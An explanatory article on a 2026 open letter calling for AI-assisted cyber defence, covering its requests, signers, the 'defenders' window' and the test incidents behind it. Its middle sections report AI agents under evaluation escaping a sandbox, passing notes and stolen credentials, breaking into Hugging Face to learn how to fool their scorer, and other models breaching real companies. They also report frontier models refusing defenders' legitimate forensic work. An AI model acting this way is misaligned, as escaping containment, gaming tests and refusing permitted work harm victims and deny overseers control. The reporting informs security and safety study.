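# The 2026 open letter on AI and cyber defence signed by OpenAI, Google and Mastercard

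## What does the letter say, and who signed it?

*A call for collective action on cyber defense* is an open letter that OpenAI published on its website on 27 August 2026. More than 100 organisations signed it at launch, including Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The letter opens, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signers expect attackers using AI to strike far more often and with more skill in the coming months, because models are improving all over the world. They say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are exposed. They also argue that the same advances let defenders repair weaknesses that have piled up for years, provided they start now.

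Accounts that date the appeal to September 2026 and give its warning as "we have little time" paraphrase this letter. The wording may come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose comment that little time remained to act is reported in a Chinese news article by Zhang (2026), *OpenAI发布网络防御集体行动公开信，百家机构签署*.

The letter is well under a thousand words long, and the signers cite no data or outside forecast for their prediction. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* pointed out that the timing is the signers' own assessment. The signers also don't specify how long the "limited window" they describe will last. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations "now only have months to prepare", which is a fair inference from that phrase and the predicted surge of attacks "in the coming months"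 rather than something the signers state.

### From flaw to fix

Most of what the signers ask for concerns repairing flaws, so it helps to follow one flaw from start to finish. Suppose a town's water utility runs its pumps with a program that engineers can reach from home through a web page. (Computers that run physical equipment are called operational technology.) Years ago, a programmer made a mistake in the login page, and anyone who sends it a certain malformed request can get in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. It may do no harm for a decade.

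Then someone finds the flaw, by reading the code or by sending the page unusual requests until one gets through. A security researcher would normally tell the manufacturer privately, while a criminal would write an exploit, a working method or small program that uses the flaw, in this case to bypass the login and switch off a pump. Researchers also write exploits to show that a flaw is real, and attackers can copy any that they publish as a "proof of concept".

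The manufacturer responds with a patch, a corrected version of the program, but releasing it doesn't protect the town until the utility installs it. Someone there has to notice that the town runs the affected product, work out who is responsible for it, make sure the new version won't stop the pumps, and install it at a quiet hour. They then have to send the malformed request to the live system again and confirm that it fails, a step that is easy to skip. The whole process, from writing the patch to checking it in place, is called remediation. If the utility can't install a patch, because the pumps can't stop or the manufacturer went out of business years ago, it can use a compensating control instead, such as disconnecting the old program from the internet so that the malformed request never reaches it.

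OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for organisations that want AI to do much of this work, divides the sequence into discovery, triage, ownership, remediation and verification, and gives a common sticking point for each. Findings wait for someone to look into them, duplicate reports hide the urgent ones, nobody knows who owns the system, a second team repeats the first team's investigation, or engineers patch the code and consider the job done without testing what is actually running. This last problem explains why the letter uses the words "verify" and "verified" a total of six times.

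Something similar to the invented case happened in 2026. After attackers hit water systems in the United States, OpenAI gave affected states and utilities access to its models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), their teams reviewed code and settings, checked which findings were real, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes while water service continued. OpenAI supplied the tools and published the account, which doesn't name any utility or give the number of flaws. It is still an example of the sequence being carried out at the kind of place the signers have in mind.

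AI can be used at nearly every step. A model that can spot the mistake in the login code can help either the researcher or the criminal, and a model that can write a patch can usually write an exploit too. An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does part or all of the attacker's work. Much of the concern is about agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent can find suspicious lines of code, test them and use the results to decide what to try next. *Big Tech calls for cyber-defense before AI attacks surge* (Truță, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used an agent defensively on his personal website. In about 15 minutes, it found 13 possible security problems, none of which would have surprised a competent human tester. The agent then helped with the repairs, which included fixing an outdated software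 component and an unencrypted connection between two hosting services.

Who can use the strongest models matters as much as what the models can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run theirs on computers they control, so they can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters (the numbers that make it work) are public. Its maker cannot take it back, and a determined user can train the safeguards out of it. The signers use "the defenders' window" to mean the temporary period when the gap between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders stronger AI than most attackers, which they can use to fix flaws first. The term comes from Brockman's essay *The Defender's Window*, and OpenAI's playbook lists the spread of open-weight models among the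 reasons older defences no longer suffice.

### Three principles

The signers begin by conceding that security had problems before AI and that the status quo "won't be enough". They list longstanding bugs, excessive permissions, misconfigured and unpatched software, weak authentication (such as a password with no second check) and technical debt (shortcuts in old systems that become expensive to undo). They add that security teams have long had too few people and too little money, above all in critical infrastructure such as water, power, hospitals and payments.

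Nothing on that list is new, and very little of it has to do with AI. The unstated reasoning seems to be that organisations could tolerate these weaknesses while attackers lacked the time and skill to find most of them. Truță says AI could change this by letting small or less skilled groups run operations that used to take expertise, time and money. If that is right, a town water system that was never worth a week of a skilled attacker's time becomes worth attacking when a machine can do the work in an hour.

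Next, the signers want to give more defenders access to "cyber-capable AI" because, they say, it brings specialist skills to teams that have no specialists and makes routine security work faster and cheaper. They also want defenders to share tools and verified fixes, so that one organisation's work protects many. In the water example, hundreds of utilities may run the same pump software, so once one has a tested patch, the others have little left to do. But an exploit that works on one utility also works on every other that hasn't installed the patch, so sharing a fix helps only as fast as people apply it.

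The third principle is collective response. The signers write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive: no single company should control the future". That claim needs an argument, since it comes a few lines after a warning about what those capabilities will do to hospitals, but they don't offer one. Presumably they mean that a world in which many countries and companies have strong defensive AI is safer than one in which they depend on a single supplier. The signers take the advance of the models as given and ask everybody else to speed up. They don't ask anyone to slow the development of models or hold back open-weight releases. Zhang compares the letter with another from July 2026, in which more than 1,100 people who work in AI asked for the means to pace its development.

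### What the signers ask of each group

The requests fall under four headings, one for each group the signers address. IEEE ComSoc's *Gates warns of “turbulent AI era;” OpenAI calls for collective action* (2026), a post on an engineering society's technology blog, dismisses them as "largely self-evident", a plea for everyone to improve their security. That criticism is fair for about half of the text, but the rest has more substance than the post acknowledges.

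The letter asks leaders of every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority, with the urgency of an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations. Companies do work like that for a few days when they discover an intruder, but it is unusual to ask them to do so before anyone has broken in. OpenAI's playbook turns the request into a six-week plan in which a company pauses lower-priority projects, names an executive sponsor and a delivery lead, and fixes its most urgent exposures while it is still drawing up an inventory of what it owns.

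One of the technical measures is "least privilege", which means giving each person and program only the access that the job requires. If the utility's web page could read the pump pressures but not change them, the broken login would do little harm. "Defence in depth" means several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. Where patching a system would disrupt an essential service, the organisation should apply compensating controls and verify them. The signers, several of which sell AI coding tools, also want buyers and builders to demand better security in new software, including code written by AI.

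The letter also advises organisations to use "capable, lower-cost models" for broad coverage and keep frontier models for the hardest problems. A bank has far more code and settings than it could afford to run through the most expensive model. A cheaper model can check all of it for known kinds of mistake, leaving the expensive one for questions that need longer reasoning, such as whether an attacker could combine three minor flaws in three systems to break in. This may be the most useful advice in the letter for a small utility, since it implies that much of the work does not have to wait for access to a restricted model.

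The signers ask **cybersecurity companies and their technology partners** to test their defences continuously against frontier cyber capabilities, whereas annual tests by hired experts have been common. They also ask them to make AI-powered defence usable for operators of critical infrastructure and to send people to help install it. Finally, they ask them to work with the manufacturers and system integrators that supply these operators, both on patches and on interim guidance about what to do until a patch exists. This is sensible because a water utility generally can't rewrite its pump controller and depends on whoever built it.

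The same paragraph states that security companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether their fixes work. Smith (2026), *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, a commentary in the trade publication CyberScoop, calls this the only sentence in the letter that works like a standard. The letter sets no target figures or dates for these measures and does not require signers to report any of them.

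The signers want governments to coordinate defence at local, national and international level, mostly through existing channels, and to pay for it, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget. They also ask governments to speed up the expansion of "trusted access" programmes, in which AI companies give vetted defenders models, or model settings, that the public cannot use. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Its general tier, Blue, covers common defensive work with the company's mainline models, and a more restricted tier, Red, gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. The signers also want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI, hands-on support and authorised testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission.

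The paragraph ends with a request to "impose costs on attackers." In security policy the phrase usually covers prosecutions, sanctions, the seizure of servers and money, and sometimes operations against the attackers' own networks. These carry very different risks, and the signers don't say which they mean. This is the only request in the letter aimed at attackers' incentives, and everything else is about making targets harder to attack.

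**Frontier AI companies.** These recommendations apply to OpenAI and three or four of its co-signers. The companies should provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially for poorly resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. They should invest in private disclosure, which means telling a program's maintainers about a flaw before making it public, and in verified fixes, so that volunteers who maintain open-source software don't just receive many more bug reports. They should also share credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and those maintainers.

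The least familiar request is that "agentic identities" be traceable and accountable. An agent often works with its user's password or a key that several programs share, so investigators can't tell from the logs whether a person or a machine acted, or whose machine it was. If each agent had its own identity, tied to a responsible person or company, an investigator could trace its actions to whoever started it, and an administrator could block that agent without locking out everyone else. The request was especially relevant in August 2026, because a month earlier OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the letter's signers. Such identities could help a defender tell known agents from unknown ones, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running an unregistered agent with an open-weight model on rented computers.

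### The signers

The security blog flyingpenguin, which is scathing about the whole exercise, sorted the first signers by sector and country. Its author counted 116 and could verify 108. Regrouped a little, that list looks like this:

| Kind of organisation | Some of the first signers |
|---|---|
| AI developers and AI coding tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Cognition, Replit |
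| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point, SentinelOne, Sophos, Okta, Trail of Bits, XBOW |
| Banks, payments, insurers and funds | Mastercard, Visa, Fiserv, Citi, Capital One, U.S. Bank, DTCC, Zurich, Citadel |
| Cloud, networks and telecoms | Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cloudflare, Akamai, Equinix, Lumen, Deutsche Telekom |
| Chips and hardware | AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Micron, Dell |
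| Business software and consulting | SAP, ServiceNow, Adobe, Snowflake, Accenture, KPMG, PwC |
| Industry and commerce | General Motors, Flexport, Shopify |
| Nonprofit | Center for Internet Security |

Security companies are the largest group of signatories. The blog lists 29 under two headings, established vendors and AI start-ups, not counting firms that audit code or run bug bounties. Signing fits what a company like Sophos already tells its customers. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, on the company's site, Peterson attributed the decision to its belief in openness and in cyber defence as a shared responsibility. Finance comes next, with about 20 signatories. Most of them buy security, which makes their signatures more interesting, because an appeal to spend more on defence is partly addressed to buyers.

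The list is also heavily American. The blog counts 87 of the 108 signatories as based in the United States, six in the European Union and none in China, India or Latin America. IEEE ComSoc likewise noted that none came from America's main geopolitical rivals. That is a real gap in a letter that asks for a "global response", though it may reflect whom OpenAI does business with more than who shares the worry.

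Published totals differ, mainly because the list kept growing. On launch day, Otto (2026) reported more than 100 signers in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, while OODAloop's *We have a limited window* gave the same count as the blog, 116. A copy of OpenAI's page from that date already lists 128 names, consistent with the "nearly 130" in SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. By 29 August, OpenAI had added a form for new signers, whose names would appear without logos once approved. On 1 September, Smith reported more than 200 signers on the public page.

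Two days later OpenAI still wrote of "more than 150 organizations". TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* gives the same figure, and the playbook OpenAI released that week has exactly 156. OpenAI's figure is most likely lower because its staff counted a few days before they published, and they may also have left out organisations that signed through the form. "More than 150" is still true if the total was 200. Since Smith's figure refers to the public page itself, "more than 200 by 1 September" is the best single answer.

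Because the list of signers has grown, any statement about who is missing depends on the list's date. The 27 August list has no hospital or water utility, although the signers name both as being at risk. Meta and Apple are also absent. Flyingpenguin's author adds that no government or regulator signed, and concludes that the victims either weren't invited or declined. But a utility with one overworked technician may not have had anyone free to clear an open letter with lawyers in late August, and governments seldom co-sign letters that companies address to them. The author also overstates the case in claiming that no internet backbone operator signed, since Lumen and Deutsche Telekom both appear in the blog's own table.

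One signer, the Center for Internet Security, has ties to the missing groups. It runs MS-ISAC, which passes threat information to thousands of American public organisations, including public hospitals and utilities. The list of signers also changed quickly. CircleID names Nokia, which was not on the first list, and on 3 September OpenAI counted "critical infrastructure" among the sectors its co-signers came from. Hospitals and utilities missing from the first list may therefore have joined later.

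### Why a payments company signed

Mastercard's executives had set out their concerns before the letter appeared, though the company may seem an odd signatory beside OpenAI because it runs no hospital and builds no frontier model. In May 2026 Ann Johnson, who heads its security business, argued that financial systems and supply chains had become so connected that an intrusion anywhere can spread. *Security in the age of agentic* (Johnson, 2026) explains that criminals who break into one organisation take confidential and personal data and use it to broaden the attack. A card network connects banks with very large numbers of shops, most of them small and without a security team. Johnson concludes that larger companies must support those that cannot afford their own defences, which is close to what the letter's signers asked for three months later.

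Mastercard has a more specific reason, which concerns AI agents. Shops and banks used to routinely block automated programs, or bots, from their systems, but once customers send agents to shop for them, some bots will be acting for customers. Johnson expects security teams to need ways to tell legitimate agents from harmful ones, and proposes "Know Your Agent" checks to catalogue and track them, modelled on the identity checks banks run on people. A companion check, "Know Your Merchant", would separate genuine websites from fraudulent ones.

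Ohanian and Fanning, also of Mastercard, illustrate the danger with an AI agent that books a work trip to Boston for a busy parent and opens a corrupted web page while comparing hotel prices. Text hidden on such a page can act as an instruction to the agent, which in this case is able to spend money. They argue that trust in such purchases will depend more on shared guardrails than on fixes by individual companies. A payment network has an interest in shared guardrails because it has to decide whether a purchase really came from the cardholder and cannot inspect every agent itself. The traceable agent identities that the letter requests would provide part of what Mastercard needs.

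Johnson argues, much as the letter does, that too many organisations still patch by hand, while AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. Yet Johnson says the most common causes of a breach are ones security teams have known about for decades: stolen credentials, unpatched vulnerabilities and exceptions to the rules. Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, Alissa Abdullah, made the same complaint at the Black Hat security conference in August. *AI agents are teaming up. People should too* (Fowler, 2026), a report on Mastercard's website, quotes Abdullah as saying that many organisations racing to adopt AI still have "baseline problems that we still haven't cleaned up".

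Mastercard also sells security, so it signed both as a vendor and as a business with a great deal to lose. In 2024 it acquired Recorded Future, a company that collects intelligence on attackers. According to Fowler, Recorded Future's analysts look for scam merchants who use AI to build convincing online shops and lure buyers through social media advertisements. When the analysts flag a shop, Mastercard blocks the payments. At the same conference, about three weeks before the letter and before OpenAI had published a deadline, Recorded Future's security chief, Levi Gundert, said defenders had "six to 12 months" before attacks overwhelmed them.

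## Why did the letter appear in August 2026?

OpenAI had put forward much of the letter's argument four months earlier in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan dated 29 April. The company wrote that attackers were already using AI to work on a larger scale, and proposed making AI-powered defence more widely available. The same month, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its skill at hacking. That summer, three AI developers discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. The worst case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the day before the letter appeared.

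The signers mention none of these incidents, so their connection to the letter is an inference, though an easy one. Brockman began *The Defender's Window* by calling the Hugging Face incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity". Crellin (2026) made the same connection in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* on the day the letter came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
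| April | A Claude model breaks into a real organisation during a test, and Anthropic doesn't notice |
| May | OpenAI agents in training start leaving each other notes, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools raise alerts about its agents |
| 8 July | Agents under test at OpenAI reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
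| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| 5 August | Meta discloses one, and OpenAI presents its findings at the Black Hat conference |
| Mid-August | Brockman publishes *The Defender's Window* |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 27 August | OpenAI publishes the letter |

### The Hugging Face incident

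In early July OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit for it. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. It relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off set of computers with no direct internet connection, to contain the agents.

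According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. They found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other requests, tools and stolen credentials. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

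Despite that access, the agents took little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its investigation, which lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. The agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and many of its credentials. The company found no tampering with publicly available models.

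The same summary gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July for the whole campaign, including preparations on other companies' systems. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took about 4,900 of those actions on 9 and 10 July, before they broke in, and 7,677 on 11 July.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging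 Face*.

The researchers also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the test's solutions. But by the time of the attack, the agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended. The automated scorer might still reject those answers, and the researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

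### May or July?

The incident began on 8 July. Willison's (2026) chronology of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, starts earlier, with a training run on 7 May. In that run and others that month, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another. On 26 May some of them got onto the internet, and a few used exposed credentials to set up pages on Hugging Face. This happened in unrelated research work, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it with the July break-in. Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts on 9 July.

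In May, OpenAI trained the prototype while the first message board was in use, and training rewarded some agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody had planned. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to think of a message board.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem early. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, investigators traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the internal service went down because the agents had overloaded it. Engineers discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The engineers closed the holes they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet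 the next day.

Hugging Face caught the break-in first. Its monitoring system uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. Its staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. They disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. According to *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), they had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

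On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking its internal systems, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in. While cleaning up, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this exchange, on 20 July, that the agents were behind the Hugging Face breach.

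In its first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but it came six days after the break-in ended, and OpenAI needed the victim's help to make the connection.

The episode gave Hugging Face a reason to support the letter's requests. Its defenders had urgently needed a capable model, but the best ones had refused their requests. OpenAI responded by adding the company to its trusted-access programme. In the same statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Five weeks later, Hugging Face signed the letter, which makes similar points.

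### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks on practice networks, and OpenAI now concluded that these abilities carried over to real networks. This was probably the most important change in its thinking that summer. In April it had based its argument on what attackers were starting to do with AI, but by late July it had seen its own agents get through both its own defences and those of a real company.

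In his August essay, Brockman wrote that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", and that OpenAI was tightening its safety requirements as a result. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks and divided the work among other teams. The article acknowledges that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, but OpenAI hadn't said who now signs off on such assessments.

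OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals it missed could have led to a faster response. It has since installed monitoring that checks the reasoning models write out as they work, and it estimates that this would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also stopped all work with the prototype and locked it away. Forlini noticed that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the test itself encouraged what happened.

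OpenAI also searched its own systems for flaws. *The defender's window is closing* (OpenAI) describes an internal "code red" that involved more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. According to a statement on that page, the effort "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". The letter uses the same words, so its first request appears to extend OpenAI's emergency order to everyone else.

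### Anthropic and Meta find the same problem

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and did not force their way out of the test environment. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

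The most serious break-in happened because a fictional target had the same name as a real company. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data and continued even after identifying the system as real. In a separate incident, a newer research model stopped when it identified the system as real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against concluding much from three cases that were not a planned experiment.

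Two other details are more relevant to the letter. The models mostly got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated back to April.

A similar incident involving Meta became public on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson telling CNN that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems after Irregular, which also tested models for Meta, accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with questions about Meta's containment and monitoring.

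By then it was hard to see the Hugging Face incident as one company's mistake. Katie Moussouris, who runs a firm that helps companies manage vulnerabilities, was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, also quotes her asking what chance other organisations have of containing these models if their makers can't. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

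The letter does little to answer such questions. It asks AI companies to make agents traceable and to share what they know about monitoring, but most of it is about everyone else's defences. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, treated the attack as a warning about AI itself, calling it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. If the main danger is that developers can't control their own models, patching hospital systems better would limit the damage but wouldn't fix the underlying problem.

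### From accident to forecast

For five days in July, the public had good reason to think that a criminal had attacked Hugging Face. The company wrote that the break-in matched the "agentic attacker" the security industry had been predicting. On 20 July, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) described a shift from hackers who use AI to operations that AI leads. The attack turned out to have come from AI agents in a test. This hardly mattered to the victim, since the same agents would have left much the same traces if a criminal had been using them.

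People took the accident as a sign of attacks to come because the agents had carried out a long intrusion against a real company without a human directing each step, and nobody had even asked them to attack it. Someone who did ask could presumably get at least as far with a similarly capable model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so criminals should have such a model before long. Brockman wrote that the incident gave "a peek" at what "a typical threat actor" would be capable of in the coming months. OpenAI went further in its technical report, telling companies to expect deliberate attacks more sophisticated than this one.

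The weak part of this argument is the word "typical". OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its paying customers can, and it found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Hundreds of them then worked on the same target for days and shared whatever they found. Few criminals could pay for that. Criminals also couldn't get the prototype, and the public model did much less. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated a break-in another agent had already worked out, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it when it tried to go further. Hugging Face was also unusually exposed because its business, unlike a water utility's, involves processing files that strangers upload.

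The objection that safeguards were missing is less convincing. OpenAI found that its agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise off-limits systems when run with the instructions and controls its customers get. That is reassuring about agents that stray by accident, but it has little bearing on a criminal who deliberately breaks in using an open-weight model with the safeguards trained out.

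The accident may also understate the danger. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. The agents were looking for material about a test, and they tried far harder to deceive its automated scorer than to deceive human investigators. A criminal would have looked for something to sell or hold to ransom, and taken more care to hide.

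Anthropic's less dramatic incidents may be better evidence for the letter's warning about hospitals and water plants. They required only victims who weren't watching and weak authentication, one of the old problems the letter lists. Many more attackers could carry out such break-ins because they don't need secret flaws or large numbers of agents. The Hugging Face attack is a better guide to what a state agency or a rich criminal gang could do soon. It would describe a typical attacker only if open-weight models matched a prototype that OpenAI never released and running hundreds of copies for days became cheap.

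## Is there a defenders' window, and how long is it?

The letter's signers assume there is a defenders' window. Brockman explains the reasoning in an essay published on 16 or 17 August (accounts differ). Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had begun releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Since then, Brockman writes, other companies have released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities are "only a few months behind the frontier", so the defenders' head start is a few months.

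OpenAI names a second advantage on the web page for its Defense Factory, a standing operation in which agents look for and repair flaws. Defenders can give a model direct access to their own code, whereas an intruder often has to work out from the outside what a system does. Defenders can also build a private copy of the system and attack that without setting off alarms. This advantage remains after an open-weight model comes out, but some defenders get little from it. A water utility rarely has the source code of its pump software, and defenders of open-source software gain little from access to the code because attackers can read it too.

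### The window as a subtraction

Neither Brockman nor OpenAI gives a formula, but the argument amounts to one:

usable window = L − (A + D + R)

L is the lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight model. A is the time a defender needs to get access to the frontier model, D is the time to discover flaws with it, and R is the time to repair them and check the repairs. If L is greater than A + D + R, the defender finishes before the capability reaches an open-weight model. If L is smaller, attackers get a model that can find the flaws before the defender has finished repairing them.

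Here are two invented organisations. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Days | Web company | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models (L) | 150 | 150 |
| Getting access (A) | 14 | 60 |
| Discovering the flaws (D) | 21 | 30 |
| Repairing and checking (R) | 14 | 180 |
| Usable window | 101 | −120 |

The web company writes its own software and can release a new version at any time. The plant stops once a year for maintenance, so a flaw found at a random time goes unrepaired for six months on average, and for up to twelve. Real industrial equipment is also slow to patch. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a commentator, Gallagher, who expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most harm to operational technology and connected devices. He complains of "sparse patching schedules" for equipment such as door controls and building ventilation.

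The web company has time to spare and the plant is late whether open-weight models trail by 120 days or 210. With a lag of 120 days, the web company has 71 days to spare and the plant is 150 days late. With a lag of 210 days, the figures are 161 days to spare and 60 days late. A compensating control, which the signers recommend, would let the plant protect itself in time. If its engineers can cut the vulnerable controller off from the internet within 14 days, the plant needs 104 days in total. That leaves 46 days to spare with a lag of 150 days, even though the flaw remains until the next maintenance stop.

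The formula is crude because it treats an organisation's flaws as one batch, when each has its own deadline. It also treats the window as closing all at once, although criminals need time to adopt a new model and choose targets. And it leaves out the time defenders need to trust their AI agents. In *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, 7AI, which sells security agents, reports that its customers' senior analysts re-ran the agents' investigations step by step for weeks before handing over more work. Defenders are slower to rely on agents because they have to answer for every mistake, while attackers can ignore the failures and keep whatever succeeds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* similarly reports that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

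### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by pairing two that score about the same and counting the months between their release dates. The most detailed public attempt is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as exploiting websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. To take it over, an agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence,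 which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at this.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers, and combined the results of several security tests into a single score (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a similar index built from many cyber benchmarks. Barry used Epoch's index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai released at the end of August (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

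| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | the best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

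In June, an official at the British institute had given much the same range, five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Brockman's "a few months" is therefore about right.

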